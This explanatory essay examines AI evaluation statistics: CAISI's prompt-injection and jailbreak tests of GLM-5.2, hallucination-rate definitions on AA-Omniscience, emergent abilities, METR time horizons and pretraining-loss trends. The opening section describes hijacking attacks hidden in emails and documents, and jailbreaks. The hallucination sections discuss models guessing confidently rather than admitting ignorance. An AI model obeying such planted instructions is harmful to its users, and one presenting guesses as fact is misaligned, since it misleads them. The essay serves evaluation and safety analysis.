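In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested 31 public hijacking attacks in a simulated office. The attacks hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events or documents. For each model and each of the 12 combinations of task and location, CAISI picked the attack that worked best on a development set, then measured its success rate on a separate test set. No attack hijacked GLM-5.2.

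The comparison is conceptually coherent even if different models faced different attacks, because the estimand for each model is the success rate of an attacker who tries the public attacks and uses the best one. Using a single attack for all models would have measured only their resistance to that attack, and a developer could do well by training against it.

The separate test set matters because the best of many results is partly luck. Suppose 31 attacks each have a true success rate of 5%, and an evaluator tries each one on 20 scenarios. If the results are independent, the best attack will appear to succeed about 17% of the time, on average. Measuring that attack again on new scenarios removes this bias. But if every attack on GLM-5.2 also failed on the development set, no attack stood out as the best, and the one used on the test set was an arbitrary choice from the 31.

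A success rate of zero also gets a standard error of zero, as GPT-5.5's perfect mathematics score did, but the real uncertainty depends on how closely the test scenarios resemble one another. If results within each of the 12 combinations always matched, there would be only 12 independent trials, and the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 22%. If the scenarios behaved like 300 independent trials, the limit would be 1%.

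The bigger doubt is whether public attacks are a valid test of robustness. Developers can train a model to resist them, so a newer model may do well on them and still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was. CAISI therefore also ran an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it covers only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs. The evidence supports CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 is "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models, but not a much stronger claim.

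The systems being compared also differ. CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards the public gets, including separate filters where the developer uses them, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. The comparison makes sense for a company choosing between these two ways of deploying an agent. It cannot show which developer trained the more resistant model, because filters may have stopped some of the attacks on the American models.

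CAISI tested jailbreaking with 30 clearly malicious requests, using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its responses less detailed, so an evaluator who counted only compliance could overrate the jailbreaks. Yet GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software but weren't framed as openly malicious. Its low compliance rate is therefore good evidence of how it responds to users who state a malicious purpose, but little evidence of how it responds to those who don't. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can also remove its tendency to refuse altogether.

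## What counts as a hallucination rate

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. As with attack success rates, a hallucination rate depends on what the evaluator divides by. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Between 14% and 24% of the model's answers were false. The reported rate is higher because it leaves out every question that the model got right.

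### The AA-Omniscience test

The 59% comes from *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced for Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer. Models get no search engine or other tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. For version 1.1, from October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were public, revised faulty ones and added new ones, for a total of 3,000.

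A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in these four groups, then

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds a point, an incorrect answer subtracts one, and any other response scores zero.

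The hallucination rate also depends on where the grader draws the line between a partial answer and a wrong one. One question asks for the energy content of a ton of coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units. An answer of 25 million is partially correct, so it lowers the hallucination rate just as a refusal would, while 28.0 million is incorrect and raises it. The original grading instructions mark some incomplete answers as incorrect, such as "1.5" when the reference is version 1.5.0 of a program, so a missing digit can count as a hallucination. A model that says it does not know but names two candidates is graded "not attempted", so it can offer guesses this way without risking an incorrect grade.

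### The same false answers, three different rates

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right, gets 12 wrong, and declines 8. Model B gets 40 right, gets 12 wrong, and declines 48.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers per question asked | 12 / 100 = 12% | 12 / 100 = 12% |
| False answers per answer given | 12 / 92 = 13% | 12 / 52 = 23% |
| Hallucination rate | 12 / 20 = 60% | 12 / 60 = 20% |
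| Net score | 68 | 28 |

Models A and B each give 12 false answers. The hallucination rate here is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Model A answers 80 questions correctly, which leaves only 20 in the denominator, so its rate is 60%, three times model B's 20%. But an answer from model B is almost twice as likely to be false.

The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. If model A learned the answers to the 8 questions it now declines, it would have 88 right and 12 wrong. Its rate would go from 60% to 100%, although it would give no more wrong answers than before.

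Reporters sometimes use the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" and gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. That definition can't be right, because correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the questions. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which works out to about 40 false answers per 100 questions.

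### How the rankings differ in autumn 2026

Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score determine the third. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48. If its accuracy is *x*%, then *x* − 0.5 × (100 − *x*) = 48, so *x* is about 65. The leaderboard page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies 12 wrong answers among the 21 per 100 that were not correct. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks below only Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so its accuracy must be between 65% and 79%, and the other figures have a range too.

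| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | False per 100 questions | False per 100 answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13 | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% to 79% | 59% | 12 to 20 | 14 to 24 | 45 to 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 21 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4 | 46 |

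The Claude and GPT models ran at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort. "Answers given" includes correct and incorrect answers but not partial ones.

Ranking the models by hallucination rate almost reverses their ranking by accuracy. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate and the fewest correct answers, while Fable 5.2 has the most correct answers and the second-highest hallucination rate. Carbon gets about 7 fewer questions right per 100 than Opus 5.5, but it has a higher net score because it also gives about 13 fewer false answers.

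A model can have a low hallucination rate because it declines mainly the questions it would otherwise get wrong, or just because it declines often. A program that declines every question has a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%. The rate also depends on the effort setting. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate, although Artificial Analysis had placed it second to Argon at high effort. At medium effort, Carbon's rate is 4%, level with Argon's.

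Small differences between these rates mean little. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is calculated only over the roughly 630 of 3,000 questions it didn't answer correctly, so its standard error is about 2 points, compared with 0.7 for its accuracy. Its rate of 57% is therefore statistically indistinguishable from GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%.

The set of questions can matter much more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model in September, on the older questions, but its rate was only 4% on version 1.1 a month later. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Corrections to the answer key may explain part of Argon's drop. When the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a hallucination, and for a model that rarely guesses, a few such questions make up a large share of its total.

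### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary benchmarks help hallucinations persist. They asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They argue that the model would make mistakes even if that text contained none. A model can learn spelling from many examples because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If it has hardly ever seen the date, it can only produce a plausible one, which will usually be wrong.

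Later training could teach the model to say it does not know. But developers want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. Under this scoring, declining never has a higher expected score than guessing, however unsure the model is. A guessed birthday, for example, is right about one time in 365, so guessing scores slightly better on average.

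Suppose Model B guessed on the 48 questions it now declines, with a 10% chance of being right on each. It would gain about 5 correct answers and 43 false ones, raising its accuracy from 40% to 45% and its false answers from 12 to 55. Real scores show the same conflict. Argon's accuracy in September was 5 points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model, so a ranking by accuracy alone would have shown a step backwards.

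### Deriving a penalty from a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how confident a model needs to be before it answers, and that the penalty for a wrong answer should match. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* and declining scores 0. A model that has a chance *q* of being right can expect

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *k*

points from answering. This is above zero when *q* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). To make a threshold *t* the break-even point, the evaluator sets *k* / (1 + *k*) = *t*, which gives

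*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. With *t* = 0.75, model A scores 80 − 3 × 12 = 44 and model B scores 40 − 3 × 12 = 4. The gap is 40 points at any threshold because both models give 12 wrong answers.

AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Other thresholds give the following scores for the same responses.

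| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Carbon | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 43 | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −29 | −91 | 17 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 has a clear lead at the threshold Artificial Analysis chose. At 0.75 it is level with both Gemini models, within the rounding of the published figures, and at 0.9 Argon comes first. The last two rows are a little unfair because the prompt didn't include the penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. A model that can judge its own confidence would have declined more often if it had. An evaluator who wants to use a threshold of 0.9 therefore has to put it in the prompt and run the test again.

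Kalai and colleagues want penalties in the main benchmarks, not only in separate tests of hallucination. Artificial Analysis (2026) partly does this in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and the complement of the hallucination rate for 5%. But because the hallucination rate is calculated only over questions the model doesn't answer correctly, a model can lose points by learning more. Fable 5.2 earns 7.9 points for its accuracy and 2.1 for not hallucinating. If it learned the answers to the 9 questions in every 100 that it now declines or answers only partly, it would earn 8.8 points for accuracy and none for not hallucinating. Its index would fall by 1.2 points, even though it knew more and gave no more false answers. The net score would rise from 67 to 76, so using it in the index would avoid the problem.

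### Objections to penalising wrong answers

Scoring may not be the main reason that models guess. Every model tested on AA-Omniscience is told that declining is better than answering wrongly, yet several leading models still guess on half or more of the questions they cannot get right. Earlier training may have made them prone to guessing. They may also be unable to distinguish the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't, in which case a penalty would encourage them to decline without helping them decide when to do so. The Gemini results suggest that not all models have this limitation, since Carbon gets 58% of the questions right and guesses on only 11% of the rest.

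Penalties can also rank a useless model highly. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of the 36 they tested in 2025. They suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. By the formula above, that would lower the threshold to one third and encourage answers that are more likely false than true. Reporting accuracy beside the net score exposes a model that always declines, and does so without lowering the threshold. The problem has also faded at the top of the ranking, where every model in the table scores at least 45.

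No single confidence threshold suits everyone. Someone looking for ideas to follow up may welcome an answer that has a 30% chance of being right, but a pharmacist who needs a dose would not. Stating the threshold in the question addresses this fairly well, because an evaluator can test the same model at several thresholds and each reader can use the relevant result. Commercial pressure is harder to address, because if customers prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, developers will have a reason to build models that guess, however benchmarks score them.

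### Testing a claim of fewer hallucinations

Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol, because the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% to 51%. Astra's accuracy was 63%, and Artificial Analysis added that the improvement had not reduced accuracy, so Sol's was presumably no higher. If both models answered 63% of the questions correctly, the comparison looks like this.

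| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 92% | 51% | 45% |
| False answers per question asked | 34% | 19% | 45% |
| False answers per answer given | 35% | 23% | 34% |

The claim holds up reasonably well. When two models have the same accuracy, the hallucination rate and the rate per question fall by the same proportion, because both models have the same number of questions they didn't answer correctly. The rate per answer given falls by less, since Astra gives fewer answers. If Sol's accuracy were lower, the reductions per question and per answer would be larger, but the reduction in the hallucination rate would not. If Sol's accuracy were 55%, for example, the reductions would be 54% per question and 46% per answer.

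The choice of denominator matters more when the models differ in accuracy. In September, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 3.4 times Argon's, but it gave 2.5 times as many false answers per question asked and 1.8 times as many per answer given. An advertisement for Argon could use any of these three ratios.

### Choosing a rate for a particular user

Someone who checks every answer will catch the false ones, so a mistake mainly wastes their time. They should look at the rate of false answers per question asked, which tells them how many they will have to find and replace, along with the accuracy. Suppose a legal researcher needs 2 minutes to check an answer and 20 to find one without help. For 100 questions, Fable 5.2 would leave them 91 answers to check and 21 questions to research, which takes about 10 hours. Argon would leave them 50 answers to check and 52 questions to research, which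 takes about 19 hours, so Fable 5.2 is the better tool for this researcher even though it gives six times as many false answers.

A user who cannot check answers needs the rate per answer given, because it measures how likely an answer they receive is to be false. On these questions the rate is about 4% for Argon and 13% for Fable 5.2, so Argon is the safer choice as long as the user can go elsewhere when it declines. Choosing by hallucination rate would often lead to the same model, but not always. Of the two invented models, B has the lower hallucination rate, even though 23% of its answers are false, compared with 13% of A's.

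The hallucination rate is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. It also suits a company that asks almost entirely about things the model could not have learned, such as the company's unpublished records. If the models behaved as they did on the test, model A would give false answers to about 60% of these questions and model B to about 20%.

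Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, so the rates per question and per answer are probably much higher than in everyday use. If Fable 5.2 knew the answer to 95% of a user's questions and still guessed on 57% of the rest, it would give about 3 false answers per 100 questions instead of 12.

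## Sudden jumps, time horizons and the scale of a trend

Forecasts of AI progress usually extend a graph of past scores. The metric on the vertical axis affects whether the curve looks smooth or sudden, how steep it is, and when it will reach a level that matters.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the idea, models perform a task no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and larger models do much better. If abilities appear this way, nobody can tell from today's models what the next one will be able to do.

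Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the metric. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and the grader gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability *p* gets the whole answer right with probability *p*²⁰, which is 12% when *p* is 0.90 and 82% when *p* is 0.99. The table shows a model whose error rate per token halves with each generation.

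| Generation | Error rate per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 20% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 0.25 | 78% |

Progress per token is steady, but the last column stays near zero for two generations and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because on 50 questions the second generation would have a 56% chance of scoring exactly zero.

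When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous metrics, most of the jumps became smooth curves, according to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. They also analysed results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found no emergent abilities under most of its metrics.

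The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes both findings. It points to tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation, where Wei and colleagues' results jump even on continuous metrics. It also questions how the BIG-Bench analysis identified a jump. The analysis used an "emergence score", which divides the total rise by the median step between models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a total rise of 85 points and a median step of 10, so their emergence score is only 8.5, below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used. If the first three models had scored 5%, 6% and 7%, the emergence score would be 85, although the last jump would have grown only from 70 points to 83. The score is very sensitive to a small median step, just as relative error is very sensitive to a reference value near zero.

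Another reply is that many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a payment to an almost correct account number goes to the wrong person. For such tasks, the steep column of the table is what affects users. This doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, because a forecaster can still use the smooth metric to predict the steep one. At generation 2, anyone who expected the error rate to keep halving could have calculated the 36% for generation 4. But the calculation requires knowing how errors cluster. If a model got every token wrong in 10% of its answers and none wrong in the rest, its accuracy per token would also be 0.90, but 90% of its answers would be fully correct instead of 12%.

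Later experiments suggest that some jumps are not caused by the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues gave two multiple-choice exams to models at many points during their training. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability a model gave the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. All three metrics began to improve only after the model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain value.

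*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous metric, the loss on each answer's worst token. This could explain how smooth averages and sudden jumps can both occur. If the share of training runs that succeed rises gradually with model size, so does the average score. But a developer who trains only one model at each size may see a jump, and cannot predict at which size it will come.

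These experiments used small models or exams, so they don't settle how common real jumps are in the largest systems. A jump on a pass-or-fail test is, by itself, weak evidence of a real one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably suggests checking whether the jump still appears when the metric, prompt and subset of questions are changed.

### Turning human working time into a measure of AI

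METR tries to avoid abstract scores by expressing a model's ability in human working time, as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR calculates it from 228 software tasks.

Software engineers first attempt each task, typically about four times, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid successes, so METR used an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times. The time the AI takes does not count, only whether it succeeds. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

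ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The model's ability determines *α*, and *β* is the drop in the log-odds of success each time the task doubles in length. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*).

For 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. Solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.386 / *β*)

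If *β* is 0.6, the exponent is −2.31 and the 80% horizon is 0.20 times the 50% horizon. The same calculation gives the horizons for other success rates.

| Success rate | Multiple of the 50% horizon | Task length if the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7 | 152 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 0.20 | 2.4 hours |
| 95% | 0.033 | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 0.005 | 3.6 minutes |

The outer rows depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, a few faulty tasks could keep any model below 99%, however short the tasks are. The slope also matters, since the 80% horizon would be 65 minutes with *β* at 0.4 and 4.6 hours with *β* at 1.

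METR's original method estimates a separate slope for each model. Nguyen and Fithian found that one slope shared by all models predicts results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same pace. Choosing 80% over 50% therefore only delays every forecast by a fixed time. With a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of six months, the delay is 2.31 doublings, or about 14 months.

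### Why the errors multiply

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It is more natural to describe this interval with ratios, since the true value could be 5.5 times as high as the estimate or 2.3 times lower, than as plus 54 or minus 7 hours, which looks extremely lopsided. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of task length, so an error in *α*/*β* is an error in the number of doublings, which multiplies or divides the horizon.

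Errors in the human times work the same way, since one engineer may take twice as long as another whether the task lasts minutes or hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these errors through the calculation. Allowing for random errors widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

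But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, so are all the horizons, which shifts the line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at six months per doubling it shifts a forecast by about seven months. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks. This bias could change the slope, but it can't be tested with the public data.

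The upper limit of 66 hours has a different cause. It is more than twice the length of the longest task in METR's set, which takes a person about 30 hours. Solving nearly all the short tasks shows only that a model's horizon is longer than those tasks, so its length has to be estimated from results on the long ones.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks that each take 16 hours. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is about 26 hours. The uncertainty of this estimate depends on how many such tasks there are.

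| 16-hour tasks | Solved | 95% interval for the success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 16 to 40 hours |
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% | 6 to 101 hours |

If the model solved all 10, the data would set no upper limit. By February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that even its expanded set of tasks was "nearly saturated". According to Nguyen and Fithian, the public chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

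### Longer is not the same as harder

The newsletter Understanding AI compares GPT-2, which could complete tasks of about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could complete tasks of around three hours, and concludes that GPT-5 can do tasks "5,400 times 'harder'". The ratio of the times is valid because time has a true zero. But difficulty need not rise in proportion to time, or even to its logarithm.

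Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and compared it with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Outside that range, it rises roughly with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Accounting for this substantially changed the estimated horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

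This doesn't undermine the overall trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. When they estimated ability directly and rescaled it, the values matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. So the chart seems to show ability well even where its labels in minutes are unreliable. The risk lies beyond 30 hours, where nobody knows how difficulty rises with time. Horizons could shoot up after a small gain in ability if another flat stretch begins there, or stall if difficulty rises more steeply.

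### Straight lines, exponential curves and Epoch's acceleration

Suppose a time horizon grows from 2.5 to 5 hours in six months. If it keeps growing by 2.5 hours every six months, it will reach 10 hours after another year and 15 after two. If it keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 20 hours after another year and 80 after two. The first forecast is a straight line on a linear axis and the second is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so extending the graph with a ruler gives different answers depending on which axis is used.

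METR's data have supported a doubling trend so far. Cotra writes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 led with about five hours, that trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, but within weeks she thought this was much too low because of Opus 4.6. The jump from 5 hours to 12 took two and a half months, which implies a doubling every two months, but a pace calculated from two such uncertain points is unreliable.

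Progress that is exponential on one scale can be linear on another. In METR's formula, the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*), where *α* is estimated ability, so adding the same amount to *α* each year multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Epoch's Capabilities Index, also a scale of estimated ability, has risen along fairly straight lines. Anyone claiming that progress has accelerated therefore needs to state the scale and show that the line bends upward on it.

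Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such bends by fitting several types of curve to four metrics and checking how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch found that the best reasoning models gained 14 index points a year and the best models without reasoning gained 6.

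The ratio of the two slopes, about 2.3, does not depend on the index's arbitrary zero or the size of its unit. It would change only if one part of the scale were stretched more than another, and the statistical model behind the index determines how much each part is stretched.

The size of the acceleration also depends on how the analyst divides the data. In an earlier analysis that included models from before 2023, Epoch AI found that the index rose 90% faster from April 2024 and METR's horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* divided the index by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. A graph of the best model from any company mostly follows the leading company, so a change at one company can look like a change in the whole industry.

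Epoch's trend line reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176 for the next leading model. At 14 points a year, that ten-point range equals almost nine months of progress.

### A sevenfold acceleration and an unknown floor

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

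Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's code. A line with one bend, fitted to the losses, falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

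The relative size of such a fall depends on the floor, which is the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. Only the loss above the floor is reducible. In a hypothetical example, the total loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, or by 5%. If the floor is 1.5, the reducible loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4, or by 20%. If the floor is 1.7, it falls from 0.3 to 0.2, or by 33%. Perplexity falls by 9.5% in both cases.

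The floor matters most when converting loss into training compute. Researchers often find that reducible loss shrinks as a power of that compute. The third column below assumes an illustrative exponent of −0.1. The last column divides each of METR's two rates by the reducible loss, assuming a loss of 2.0 in the slow period and 1.9 in the fast one.

| Assumed floor | Fall from 2.0 to 1.9, as a share of reducible loss | Increase in computing needed for that fall | Acceleration in relative terms |
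|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.7 times | 7.5 times |
| 1.5 | 20% | 9 times | 9 times |
| 1.7 | 33% | 58 times | 11 times |

In practice, a researcher would estimate the power and the floor together from the same data, which would bring the rows closer. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham need no floor for their headline figure because they compare absolute rates, and subtracting a constant from every loss leaves both slopes unchanged. Comparing absolute rates is sensible when nobody knows the floor, but it probably understates the relative acceleration of a loss that is approaching its floor.

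The ratio of 7.1 is also weak because its denominator, the earlier rate, is close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change, starting with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. If a new method splits the same text into 90 tokens instead of 100, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 2.0 to 2.2, which would hide some of the early progress. If the change had hidden 0.01 of progress a year, the earlier rate would be 0.032 and the ratio 4.9. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI used little text for the test, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

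The absolute figures are harder to dismiss. At the fitted rates, the loss fell by less than 0.1 between 2022 and the bend in February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. The cause of the bend is less clear. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 brought two years of research together at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects a backlog, and extending it would overestimate future progress. Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses fits this account, since OpenAI released GPT-4.5 fourteen months before GPT-5.5.

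Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At Epoch's older rate of 6 points a year, that gap equals more than three and a half years of progress.

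The loss and the capability indexes therefore show the acceleration at different times. OpenAI's loss barely moved in 2024, when Epoch's index sped up, and fell quickly in 2026, when the index stayed on trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in a lightly reviewed December note that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

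### Which success level and scale suit a safety forecast

The right success level depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can try again. A company that lets an agent change its software unsupervised needs at least the 80% horizon, and probably a much stricter one. A forecast of misuse should use lower success rates, since a criminal who can discard nine failures needs only a 10% chance. If the slope is 0.6 and horizons double every six months, models reach any given task length at 10% success almost two years before they reach it at 50%, and about three years before they reach it at 80%. A forecaster who chose the 80% horizon because it seemed cautious would therefore date this kind of misuse about three years too late.

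Repeated attempts help less than a model's success rate suggests. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with the 60% they would expect if attempts were independent. At its 50% time horizon, a model mostly solves about half of the tasks reliably and the other half hardly ever. An attacker set on one particular attack may therefore gain little from a second attempt, but one who can choose among many targets gains more.

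Reporting horizons at more than one success rate also helps with measurement. When the 50% horizon is close to the length of the longest available tasks, the 80% horizon still falls in a range with plenty of tasks. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be around 2.4 hours. Because it is better measured, it can show whether progress continues, even if the 50% horizon is more closely related to the danger.

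A logarithmic axis suits time horizons because their errors are multiplicative, but a reader who has to prepare needs a date. If the level of concern is a month of human work, or 160 hours, a 50% horizon that starts at Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every six months would reach it in about 22 months. The interval around the 12-hour estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours, widens this to between 8 and 30 months, without counting uncertainty in the doubling time. A safety plan should probably use the early end of that range, because preparing too soon does less harm than preparing too late.

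Loss can reveal a change in pretraining before anyone has finished the later stages, and an absolute rate with its dates is enough for that narrower purpose. We can't yet use loss to predict when a particular danger will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Du and colleagues identified each of their tipping points only after models had passed it, so the tipping points have the same limitation.

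## Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

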